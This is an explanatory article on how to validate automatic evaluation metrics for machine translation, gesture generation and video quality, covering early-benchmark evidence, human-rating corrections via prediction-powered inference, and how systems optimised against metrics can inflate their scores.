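Researchers with a varied set of models can cover several uses by reporting the correlation over all of them, the correlation without outliers, and the pairwise accuracy for small, medium and large differences in metric score. Small differences need the most human ratings. Deutsch, Dror and Roth suggest asking people to compare similar systems directly, instead of rating systems of very different quality one at a time. Detecting a difference half as large still takes about four times as many ratings, so a team with a fixed budget may have to choose a few close pairs and collect many ratings for each.

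## What can be claimed before enough models exist

The makers of a new benchmark can seldom choose a suitable set of models for a validation study, because hardly anyone has run a model on the benchmark yet. The *grace period* is the time after a benchmark's release when researchers have scored too few distinct models to test its metric at model level. This is not an established term, and it doesn't mean that a metric deserves more trust because it is new.

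### Four reasons for the shortage

Sometimes researchers have run too few models. In *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation* (2026), 62 people rated the naturalness of animated gestures from 1 to 5. Recorded human motion averaged 3.58, and the only two models averaged 3.11 and 2.95. Even with 1,410 ratings, the difference between the models was not significant (p = 0.071), so their order may be wrong. Even if it is right, a metric that scores recorded motion above both models would have an even chance of matching it by luck. The obvious remedy is to run more models, including older ones that anyone can download.

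A benchmark may have many models but few independent ones. If a leaderboard lists 12 models from three developers, adding models from other developers would help most.

More models don't help if they all score close to zero or close to the maximum. Suppose 12 models each solve between 0 and 4 of a benchmark's 200 tasks. A score of 1% has a standard error of 0.7 points, which means much of the difference between the models is noise. The organisers need to add easier tasks or wait for better models. If all the scores are near 100%, they need harder tasks.

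Finally, there may be enough models but little money for human ratings. A pilot study can show how many ratings are necessary. Wei describes this for direct assessment, a rating method that WMT adopted in 2017. Researchers first collect 100 ratings for each of a few translations. They then find how many of the 100 they must average before the result closely matches the average of the rest, and collect only that many for the other translations. For a test at model level, a small budget is usually better spent on a modest number of ratings for each of 15 models than on a large number for each of five.

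### What early evidence can show

Researchers can collect some evidence about a metric before they have enough models:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of single outputs | Item-level agreement and typical mistakes | Whether the metric favours some models |
| Older or deliberately weakened models | Whether the metric notices large differences in quality | Whether it can rank strong, similar models |
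| Artificial systems that mix real models' outputs | More precisely, how metrics compare on these same models | How they would do on other models |
| Text damaged on purpose | Whether the metric reacts to chosen errors | Whether people would weigh those errors the same way |

Comparing a model with a weakened copy of itself is better for exposing a bad metric than for confirming a good one. If people clearly prefer the original but the metric scores the copy higher, the metric has failed an easy test. Passing is only weak evidence that the metric works, because real comparisons usually involve much smaller differences.

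Ratings of single outputs are most useful if someone reads the cases where the metric and people disagree. Wei suggests looking at good outputs with the lowest metric scores and bad outputs with the highest, and found even five or ten examples instructive. In Chinese-to-English data from 2017, a version of BLEU for single sentences gave 0.71 to a two-word translation that left a person's name in Chinese characters, because the translation matched most of a very short reference. It gave 0.07 to a good paraphrase that used different words from its reference. The outputs of a single model can reveal faults like these, but a few examples can't show how common the faults are or whether they affect some models more than others.

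### Validating metrics on damaged text

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested whether damaged text can replace human ratings. Their method has three steps:

1. An LLM receives a good text, such as a reference translation, and rewrites it with a set level of damage, from 0 (a harmless paraphrase) to 5 (severe fabrication).
2. Each metric scores the damaged texts against the originals.
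3. The Spearman correlation between the scores and the damage levels, with its sign reversed, shows how well each metric detects the damage.

To check the method, they also validated the same metrics in the usual way, with human ratings of real outputs. They then calculated the *meta-correlation*, which is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of results across metrics. It is 1 if damaged text and human ratings put the metrics in the same order of merit. They used seven metrics with various settings, and three LLMs to do the damage, each with two kinds of prompt. The meta-correlation depended heavily on the task and often on the LLM and prompt:

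| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Translating Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translating English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translating English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

For summaries, one LLM produced a meta-correlation of 0.83 and another only 0.04. Instruction wording mattered less, at least for questions in Czech, where five variants changed the result little. Eigler and colleagues call damaged text a reliable proxy for human judgement, particularly in question answering. The Czech results support this claim, but those for summaries and most translation are too weak or too uneven to do so. Someone with a new task and no human ratings would not know which LLM to trust, and the team accepts that a small set of human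 ratings may still be necessary to check the method.

The correlation for Czech to Ukrainian is high partly because a few of the metrics are terrible. The standard version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it fails on Ukrainian text, and any sensible test will rank it near the bottom. A few terrible models can raise a metric's correlation with human judgements in the same way. The different settings of one metric are also near-copies of each other, so the data points provide less evidence than their number suggests.

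A meta-correlation of 1 would show only that human judgements and damage levels put the metrics in the same order, so the best metric could still be poor. For example, the meta-correlation is perfect if three metrics have correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with human judgements and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with the damage levels. A perfect meta-correlation also wouldn't show that the metrics rank models correctly, because the human-based validation in this study used single outputs, pooled across texts. Damaged texts that all come from one LLM can't reveal a bias towards another model's style. The method is most useful for eliminating metrics, since a score that doesn't fall as the damage increases is probably not measuring quality.

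### Gesture generation: a ranking by people

Researchers who generate gestures for speaking robots and game characters have planned a leaderboard that ranks models by human ratings. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (Nagy, Voss et al., 2024) reviewed 24 papers from leading graphics and vision conferences and found that all of them reported automatic metrics. The most common was the Fréchet Gesture Distance, which uses a neural network to describe motion and compares the statistics of generated and real motion. There is no standard network, and researchers often train their own without checking that it captures what people notice. The paper cites two experiments that compared gesture metrics with human opinion, and neither found a strong correlation for any metric.

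This is a better reason for distrust than a lack of tests. The field's problem was a lack of comparisons between different researchers' models, more than a shortage of models. Of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 models in the review, people had directly compared only 19. Yet there were enough models for the field's 2023 contest, the GENEA Challenge, to compare 14 using 1,223 participants.

Nagy and colleagues planned to repeat large human studies several times a year. Developers would submit gestures for a fixed set of speech recordings, and the organisers would choose 50 to 100 short clips for people to judge. They planned to combine the studies using the *Bradley–Terry model*, as Chatbot Arena does. It gives each gesture model a strength s, so that the probability of people preferring A to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The leaderboard would also show automatic scores, but as secondary information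 to guide developers.

Human ratings of gestures need care too. In the first GENEA Challenge (2020), people rated how well the gestures suited the speech. Real human motion taken from unrelated speech beat every model, presumably because it looked natural. A metric that agreed with these ratings might therefore have measured naturalness instead of fit. To separate the two, later challenges showed people two clips from the same source, one with the right motion for the speech and one with mismatched motion, and asked which matched better. If people choose the right clip only about half the time, the gestures have little to do with what the speaker is saying.

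The organisers also planned to publish all the submitted gestures and human responses, which others could use to develop and test better metrics. But to save money, they intended to exclude most models that would clearly finish in the bottom half, using automatic scores for a first check and their own inspection for the final decision. This may hinder that work, because it would narrow the range of quality in the data and lower the correlations of any metric later tested on it. Keeping a few weak models would make the data more useful.

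Researchers in the field still run human studies. *RoboGesture* (2026), which generates gestures for humanoid robots, had 100 people choose between pairs of videos because automatic metrics could not fully measure the qualities that matter to viewers.

### Video quality: a large test that endorsed no metric

The Video Quality Experts Group formed in 1997 to test automatic metrics that the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communication standards, might recommend for television. In its first test, described in *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000), ten organisations each submitted a metric. The test used 20 short scenes and 16 video systems, most of which compressed the picture. Independent laboratories chose the scenes and gave them to the entrants only after the deadline, so nobody could tune a metric to them. At eight laboratories,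 297 viewers cast 26,715 votes. They rated the original and processed versions of each clip without knowing which was which, and the difference between the two ratings was the human score.

The test had four parts, for low and high picture quality in each of the two main television formats (50 Hz and 60 Hz). Each part used 90 clips, from ten scenes and nine systems. VQEG left out one entry because its developers had scored only some of the clips, and added a simple formula called PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) for comparison. PSNR depends only on the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and processed pictures. These are the Pearson correlations with human scores for PSNR and three of the nine remaining metrics, after VQEG fitted a curve to allow for relationships that are not straight lines:

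| Part | PSNR | KPN/Swisscom | NHK/Mitsubishi | EPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz, low quality | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50 Hz, high quality | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 60 Hz, low quality | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 60 Hz, high quality | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Each of these three metrics came first in one part, but in the last part none of the nine beat PSNR. Depending on the measure of agreement, seven or eight of the nine were statistically equivalent to each other and to PSNR. VQEG concluded that no metric could replace human viewers and recommended none of them.

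The significance test compared four results per metric, one for each part, so it could easily have missed a real difference. VQEG also calculated its correlations on single clips, which may have understated how well a metric could rank video systems. NTIA, a US government agency, commented that its metric explained nearly all the differences between systems' average quality and failed mainly on particular scenes. VQEG was still right to wait, because a metric that does well in one format and badly in another is a poor choice for an international standard.

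VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) describes a second test with a narrower focus on the distribution of digital television. The test had one part for each of two formats, and each part covered a wide range of quality instead of separating low from high. Each metric had to align the processed clips with the originals itself. The organisers had done this carefully in the first test, which may have helped PSNR. VQEG also added an F-test, which compares a metric's squared errors with those of an ideal metric that predicts the average rating of every clip exactly.

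Six metrics completed the second test. The best correlation was 0.94 in the 525-line (60 Hz) part, against 0.80 for PSNR, and 0.90 in the 625-line (50 Hz) part, against 0.73. The best metrics were significantly better than PSNR on the F-test, although none was as good as the ideal. All six metrics would have counted as equal under VQEG's older method, which required correlations to differ by 0.35 in one part and 0.55 in the other. That requirement was far too strict because the method applied the margin for Fisher's z to ordinary correlations and counted viewers instead of clips.

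The wider range of quality may explain part of the improvement, but PSNR's correlations were no higher than in the first test. This is only a rough check because PSNR depends on how well the clips are aligned. In the 525-line part, three organisations' versions of PSNR had correlations of 0.61 to 0.79 with viewers' ratings.

VQEG judged some of the metrics good enough to recommend, and the ITU standardised four of them in 2004, according to VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase II (FRTV-II)*. VQEG's *Multimedia Phase I* reports that after a later test, in 2008, the ITU declined to recommend any of the metrics that work without the original video, because they performed too poorly.

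The first test also produced a large set of rated clips. CPqD, a Brazilian research centre, added the test's results to the databases behind its metric, which then had the highest correlation in the 625-line part of the second test. Once released, however, such data can no longer provide a blind test. VQEG's *Full Reference Television Phase I (FRTV-I)* warns against comparing metrics trained on the released data with metrics that scored the clips unseen.

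### Should a benchmark publish an unvalidated score?

Developers have little reason to run their models on a benchmark that reports no results, so organisers who wait for a proper validation may never get the models they need for one. This is the main argument for publishing scores before they are validated. An unproven score can also have modest uses, such as finding a model that is obviously broken.

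The main argument against publishing is that people tend to keep using early scores and rankings. BLEU became a standard after a first validation on five systems, and gesture researchers kept reporting metrics that had shown no strong correlation with human opinion. Publication can also distort later validation, because once developers use the score to choose between versions of their models, the leaderboard fills with models selected for high scores. A validation study on those models may then find lower agreement with human judgements than a study on models whose developers had never seen the score.

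Organisers can meet much of the need for early results without publishing a ranking. They can release each model's outputs and scores, list the models alphabetically, and say that a higher score is not yet evidence of a better model. Readers can still sort the list by score, but the organisers will not have announced a winner.

Another compromise is to label the ranking as provisional. This works best if a better ranking is due soon, as it was for WMT25's preliminary ranking. A label with no end date commits the organisers to nothing and may stay up for years. A label such as "tested on four models from two developers, and not shown to rank models as people do" is more useful than "provisional" because it specifies what is missing. People who quote a score elsewhere will tend to drop either label, but they are more likely to keep a version number such as 0.1 if it is part of the metric's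 name.

### A rule for ending the grace period

An *exit rule* states in advance what evidence will end the grace period. Without one, organisers can keep adding models, or trying different measures of agreement, until the metric passes. VQEG's *Evaluation of new methods for objective testing of video quality* (1998), the plan for the first test, is a partial precedent. It set out the measures of agreement before there were any results, and listed how a metric's errors compared with the differences between groups of viewers as an important consideration. It set no numerical pass mark, so the final decision was a matter of judgement, and VQEG later modified one of the measures.

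The following rule is an illustration, not a standard:

1. **Models:** The first test takes place when the benchmark has 20 independent models, counting close variants as one, with scores well away from zero and the maximum.
2. **Interval:** Without outliers, the 95% interval for the model-level correlation must lie entirely above 0.70.
3. **Close pairs:** The leaderboard treats two models as tied if their metric scores differ by less than half a standard deviation. Of the pairs that differ by between half and one standard deviation, the metric must order at least 80% as people do.
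4. **Timing:** The organisers fix the metric before collecting the ratings. If it fails, they may test it once more, at 30 models. If it fails again, or if two years pass without enough models, they must rank by human ratings or remove the ranking.

The second condition is hard to meet with few models. The last column below gives the chance that a good metric, with a true correlation of 0.90, would meet it:

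| Independent models | Observed correlation needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.89 | 55% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 70% |
| 30 | 0.85 | 88% |

Failing at 20 models therefore doesn't prove that a metric is bad, which is why the rule allows a second attempt. But a second attempt also gives a weak metric another chance to pass by luck. A metric with a true correlation of only 0.70 has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least one of two attempts is up to 5%. Testing again after every new model would increase that chance further.

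The third condition guards against a metric that does well only on easy comparisons. With 20 models and normally distributed scores, about 46 of the 190 pairs would fall in the range it covers. We would expect a metric with a true correlation of 0.90 to order about 85% of those pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.70 about 70%. The observed share could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, so this condition is only a rough check and cannot replace the second. The human ratings must also be precise enough to show which model in each close pair is better.

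Half a standard deviation is an arbitrary margin for a tie. A method that ITU (2004) recommended for video metrics can help organisers choose a better margin. It compares a metric's scores for each pair with people's judgements and counts three kinds of error. In a *false tie*, people see a difference but the scores are within the margin. In a *false differentiation*, the scores differ by more than the margin but people see no difference. In a *false ranking*, people see a difference but the scores differ by more than the margin in the opposite direction. A wider margin produces more false ties but fewer errors of the other two kinds, so organisers can choose the margin with the fewest errors overall, or give more weight to the most harmful errors. In the 525-line part of VQEG's second test, NTIA's metric was wrong for 18% of pairs at its best margin, compared with 32% for PSNR.

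## Using an unproven metric together with a few human ratings

Researchers can use a metric that hasn't passed a validation study to compare two models if people also rate a random sample of the outputs. *Prediction-powered inference* uses those ratings to estimate the metric's error on these two models and correct for it. Two models are enough because the sample size is the number of rated inputs, not the number of models.

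Collecting more automatic scores is no substitute for this correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for a judge that marks each output as good or bad. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q₁ the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. With enough outputs, the judge's pass rate settles at

θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

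Suppose 60% of model A's outputs and 50% of model B's are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones from either model. If it also accepts 20% of A's bad outputs but 35% of B's, perhaps because B writes more fluently, both models get a pass rate of 65%. Scoring more outputs with the same judge would reduce the random error in these pass rates, but it would not show that A is better.

### How the correction works

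Suppose two models have each produced outputs for the same 1,000 inputs.

1. The metric scores all 2,000 outputs. For each input, we subtract B's score from A's.
2. We choose 100 inputs at random, and people rate both models' outputs for them. We subtract B's rating from A's in the same way.
3. On these 100 inputs, we compare the average metric difference with the average human difference. The gap between them is an estimate of the metric's error.
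4. We subtract this error from the metric's average difference on the other 900 inputs.

Suppose system A leads system B by 5 points on the metric across the 900 unrated inputs and by 6 points across the 100 rated ones, where human raters put A ahead by only 3. The metric overstates A's lead by about 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 5 − 3 = 2 points.

If the metric is very noisy, this correction can add more noise than it removes. The general formula therefore includes a tuning weight, λ, which sets how much the metric counts:

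estimate = λ × m(unrated) + h(rated) − λ × m(rated)

Here m is the average metric difference and h is the average human difference. With λ = 1 the estimate is 2 points, as above. With λ = 0 it is 3 points, the result from the human ratings alone, and with λ = 0.5 it is 2.5 points.

To see why a biased metric does not bias the estimate, we can rearrange the formula:

estimate = h(rated) + λ × ( m(unrated) − m(rated) )

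The inputs that people rated were chosen at random, so over many repetitions the metric's average difference would be the same in both groups, and the term in brackets would average zero. If the metric unfairly added 8 points to B's score on every input, both averages would fall by 8 and the error would cancel out. Judging by the metric, the 100 rated inputs in the example happened to suit A slightly better than the other 900, so the formula lowers the human estimate a little.

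### Deriving the saving

Gao and colleagues, in their 2026 study of which metrics save the most annotation, work out how many human ratings this method saves. With n rated and u unrated inputs, the variance of the estimate is

V(h)/n − 2λC/n + λ²V(m)(1/n + 1/u)

where V(h) and V(m) are the variances of the human and metric differences from input to input, and C is their covariance. The first term is the variance we would have with human ratings alone. The second is the reduction from the metric, and the third is the noise that the metric adds. The total is smallest when

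λ = C / ( V(m)(1 + n/u) )

This weight also converts metric points into human points, so the two scales need not match. Putting it back into the variance gives

V(h)/n × ( 1 − r² × u/(n + u) )

where r is the Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences. If there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, u/(n + u) is close to 1 and the variance falls by a share of about r². Since the variance of a human-only estimate is inversely proportional to the number of ratings, the same share of the ratings becomes unnecessary:

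| Correlation of the differences | Share of ratings saved | Ratings that do the work of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 455 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 320 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 180 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 95 |

These figures assume a large supply of unrated inputs. If a test set has only 1,000 inputs and people rate 320 of them, a metric with a correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of ratings needed by 24%, so the 320 ratings give as precise an estimate as 424 would without the metric. If people rate every input, the metric adds no precision.

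The correlation in the formula is calculated over inputs, for the differences between two particular models. Its sign does not matter because λ can be negative, so a metric with a correlation of −0.6 saves as many ratings as one with 0.6.

### Savings on translation data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT data sets from 2022 to 2024, each with 11 to 17 systems. They repeatedly sampled 20 to 200 inputs to treat as rated and 800 to treat as unrated, then compared each estimate with the difference in human ratings over the whole data set. When they used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

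To rank metrics by their usefulness for this purpose, the study introduces the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* (PPSR). It is the squared correlation of the differences, calculated for each pair of systems and averaged over all pairs. The savings were small even for the best metrics, all of which are neural networks trained on human ratings:

| Data set | Best metric | Ratings saved | Saved by BLEU |
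|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |

For Japanese to English, a team that would otherwise need 500 ratings would still need about 450. A 10% reduction can be worthwhile in a large project. If annotating a contest like WMT26 takes 1,700 hours, it would save 170 hours. A team that needs 100 ratings would save only about 10, which hardly justifies the extra work.

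PPSR is a theoretical figure, so the team also counted how many ratings each metric saved in practice when a test had to detect the true difference 80% of the time. Across metrics, PPSR correlated with these practical savings at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the data set.

Good model-level agreement did not reliably predict the saving. For Japanese to English, the metric XLsim had the highest model-level Pearson correlation of all 35 metrics, at 0.987, but saved only 5.6%. PPSR's rankings were closer to those of Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which also uses differences between outputs for the same input. PPSR distinguished between more pairs of metrics than any model-level measure. For Japanese to English, it found significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs, compared with 338 for soft pairwise accuracy. But PPSR measures a metric's usefulness only for this method, so a high PPSR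 doesn't mean that the metric ranks models correctly by itself.

The savings are small partly because metrics are worse at predicting the difference between two systems' scores than at predicting a single system's scores. For Czech to Ukrainian, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for scores but 0.25 for differences. Taking differences removes the part of the correlation that comes from some texts being harder to translate than others, as it does in PDP.

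It is still better to have people rate both systems on the same inputs. For English to Russian, using different inputs for each system would have increased the variance of a human-only comparison by 181% on average, so the same precision would have required almost three times as many ratings. Using the same inputs therefore saved far more ratings for this language pair than any metric did. For English to Chinese, the variance would have increased by only 16%.

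Newer judges may save more. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a PDP of 0.736 on the WMT26 data, which gives 0.54 when squared. In the six older data sets, the best metric's saving was between 52% and 95% of its squared PDP, which would suggest a saving of roughly 28% to 51% for Gemini. This estimate is crude, and better judges are not the only reason it is high. The much older chrF also scored far higher on the WMT26 data than on the earlier sets, so the differences between translations may have been easier to detect.

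### Why the savings have a ceiling

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already tried essentially the same correction on summaries and answers to questions, using 10,000 human judgements. The correction reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator based on the same ratings and metric has a lower worst-case variance, so a better formula would not have helped without further assumptions.

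Their analysis separates two causes of the small saving:

share saved = ρ² / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the metric's correlation with the average that unlimited raters would give, and γ is the variance between raters divided by the variance of that average across outputs. This is the r² of the previous formula with the rater noise made explicit. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half of the ratings. If the ratings had been noise-free, the metrics tested would have saved 30% to 41% of them.

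Asking people to correct each summary instead of scoring it lowered the noise, γ, to 0.36 and raised the ceiling to 74%. But a correction cost about $0.40, while a set of scores cost about $0.15. The lower noise reduces the number of ratings needed by about a third, which does not offset a price 2.7 times as high.

The judge's accuracy also limits how many human labels it can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can save more than half of the human labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The correlation between the verdicts and the truth is highest if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10 right ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, so the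 judge can save at most 44% of the labels. This limit approaches 50% as both the model and the judge become more accurate.

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than this limit allows. The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model, for instance because it is given a reference answer.

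The saving also depends heavily on the judge. *The RAT* (2026), a statistical model for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, combined 200 human-rated examples with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The judge accepted so many bad answers that large numbers of its labels could not replace even a modest number of human ones. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so this result is weak evidence of how many human ratings the best current judges could save.

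In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to derive a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge makes the human ratings about as informative as 1.5 times as many ratings alone. None of the metrics in the six WMT data sets reaches 0.2. However, Arawjo's threshold is a judgement about costs, and a large project with a free metric could reasonably accept a lower value.

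### Two comparisons that a judge got wrong

Even when it saves few ratings, the correction can prevent a wrong conclusion. Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a free program that applies prediction-powered inference to common statistical tests, and demonstrates it with a story about a student building a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The student adds two dozen style rules to the prompt to make the feedback plainer. An LLM judge then scores the old and new versions out of 25 on 60 interview transcripts.

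The scores are synthetic. Arawjo built in a true improvement of 1.5 points and a judge that rewards length, which nearly cancels the improvement because the plain feedback is shorter. These are the results:

| | New version minus old | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | −0.08 | −1.15 to 0.98 |
| Corrected with 15 human labels per version | +1.43 | 0.53 to 2.32 |

The student would have dropped a useful change, even though the judge's absolute agreement with the human scores on the labelled outputs was 0.83, measured by an intraclass correlation, a close relative of the concordance coefficient. An error of one or two points out of 25 hardly lowers this coefficient when the scores are widely spread, but here the error was about as large as the difference the student wanted to measure. Over 60 random draws of the synthetic data, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points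 and the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.24. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the draws.

A second demonstration uses real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters gave the topics similar average scores, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a 1-to-5 scale, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six LLM judges also scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. This panel overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. With so many essays, these small errors produced a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), even though the panel's agreement with people was respectable, with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

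After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated this with 300 random selections of the human-scored essays, and the corrected analysis reported a false finding in 3.7% of them. Using the human scores alone gave the same rate, so adding the judges did not reduce the risk of a false finding. It did improve precision, since 30 human scores per topic combined with the judges' scores were about as precise as 47 human scores alone.

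Arawjo's simulations suggest that high agreement can make false findings more likely. With ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to the normal 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because random errors widen the confidence interval, which hides a bias. A judge with the same bias but fewer random errors gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

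### What the correction depends on

The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the inputs people rate are chosen at random. If researchers choose short outputs because they are quicker to read, they measure the judge's error only on short outputs, and a judge that overrates long ones will seem less biased than it is. Random choice is harder on websites that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on the method assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance. The paper extends the method to this case.

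The correction cannot remove errors that the raters share with the judge, such as a preference for long answers.

With few ratings, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty. Gao and colleagues simulated comparisons of two equally good models, in which a standard test should report a difference 5% of the time. With 20 rated inputs, a test based on the normal distribution reported one in 7% to 12% of cases, depending on the data. The main cause is that 20 ratings are too few to estimate the variances and the covariance that determine λ. A permutation test, which soft pairwise accuracy uses for its p-values, stayed within half a percentage point of 5%. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. Arawjo's program does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and the paper recommends at least 30.

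A small sample also exaggerates the saving. A squared correlation can't be negative, so a metric with no relation to quality will appear to save about 7% on average with 15 rated inputs and 3% with 30. Some of the real savings in the WMT data are not much larger. If a judge agrees with people on every labelled output, the formula treats it as flawless. But a judge that matches people on all 30 labelled outputs could still be wrong about 10% of the rest. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition and disclosing this. The judge is wrong by the smallest possible amount on both, too high on one and too low on the other.

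Researchers who use human labels to improve a judge's prompt need a separate set of labels for the correction. Otherwise they fit the judge to the labelled outputs and underestimate its error on the unlabelled ones. Arawjo recommends new labels even after an informal change, such as rewording the prompt after reading a few disagreements.

Each new model needs its own human ratings, because the metric's error on model C can't be inferred from its error on models A and B. If people have already rated A and B on 100 inputs, researchers can have C rated on the same 100 and reuse the old ratings, as long as the raters and instructions are comparable. At 100 ratings per model, a leaderboard of 20 models would need 2,000 ratings, plus 100 for each model or new version added.

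## When a metric must be revised

A metric can stop agreeing with human judgements when developers tune their models to it or when new kinds of models appear, even if its code hasn't changed. Sometimes the metric was flawed from the start, but the flaw only begins to matter once models are good enough.

### Optimisation against the metric

The 2025 WMT translation contest offers the clearest recent case. For most language pairs the organisers first ranked the systems by a combination of five automatic metrics, then had people rate about 18 systems per pair. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people rated. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report its human ranks:

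| Human rank | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | English to Korean |
| 1–4 | English to Italian |
| 2 | English to Czech, English to Russian |
| 2–3 | Czech to Ukrainian |
| 2–4 | English to Chinese, English to Serbian |
| 3–7 | Japanese to Chinese |
| 4–5 | English to Ukrainian |
| 4–7 | Czech to German |
| 5 | English to Icelandic |
| 5–6 | English to Estonian |
| 6 | English to Maasai |
| 8–12 | English to Japanese |
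| 11–16 | English to Egyptian Arabic |
| 19 | English to Bhojpuri |

A range means the ratings did not clearly separate the system from its neighbours. The ranks also count the human translation as an entrant. Bhojpuri is the only pair in which the automatic ranking did not put Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

The organisers describe the system's scores from human judges as considerably lower than those of the top systems, which is a little harsh. Its rank range starts at 3 or better in half of the pairs, and it was the best of the small open-weight systems in ten. The system was strong, but the automatic ranking was wrong to place it first.

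Two of the bad results probably have other causes. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and annotators scored such translations near zero. For Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, which counts shared characters and words, and human annotators gave even the best system only 9.8 points out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the rest. Its developers used reinforcement learning to favour translations that scored well on the trained metric xCOMET-XXL and the LLM judge GEMBA. The automatic ranking also used GEMBA, with different language models, and a smaller version of xCOMET.

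Re-ranking, in which a system generates several translations and keeps the one with the best metric score, has a similar effect that is easier to calculate. Suppose a system generates eight translations of each text. Their quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the metric's errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 6. The metric scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 6²), or 6.7. The highest of eight normally distributed scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so re-ranking raises the system's metric score by 9.5 points. Only a fifth of this gain, 3²/(3² + 6²), or 1.9 points, comes from better translations. The other 7.6 points come from metric errors that favour the system.

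A rival system that was 4 points better and doesn't re-rank is still 2.1 points better, but it now scores 5.5 points lower on the metric. Testing on more texts won't help, because re-ranking selects errors in the same direction on every text.

The metrics developers have used for re-ranking may be even worse at it than in this example. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how often metrics and LLM judges picked the translation that people rated highest from eight of the WMT25 translations of each text. Choosing at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. For English to Chinese, six older metrics succeeded 14% to 18% of the time and the best LLM judge 22%, but with 198 texts that difference could be due to chance. For English to Russian, the best judge reached 37%, while no older metric with a reported figure exceeded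 18%.

Optimising for a metric doesn't necessarily make the outputs worse. *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, an annotated bibliography, lists a 2010 study by Cer, Manning and Jurafsky in which tuning translation systems towards BLEU gave reasonable results by human judgement. In the re-ranking example, quality also rises a little, but the score rises much more.

### How to detect it

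The usual sign that a system has been optimised for a metric is that its lead shrinks on metrics its developers did not use. In the example, a second metric with unrelated errors would show only the real gain of 1.9 points. If its errors were the same size as the first metric's and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would show a gain of 5.7 points. Two metrics trained on the same human ratings share some errors, so they offer less protection than two metrics with unrelated errors.

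The scores for English to Czech, from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, show such a pattern beside the later human ratings:

| System | xCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
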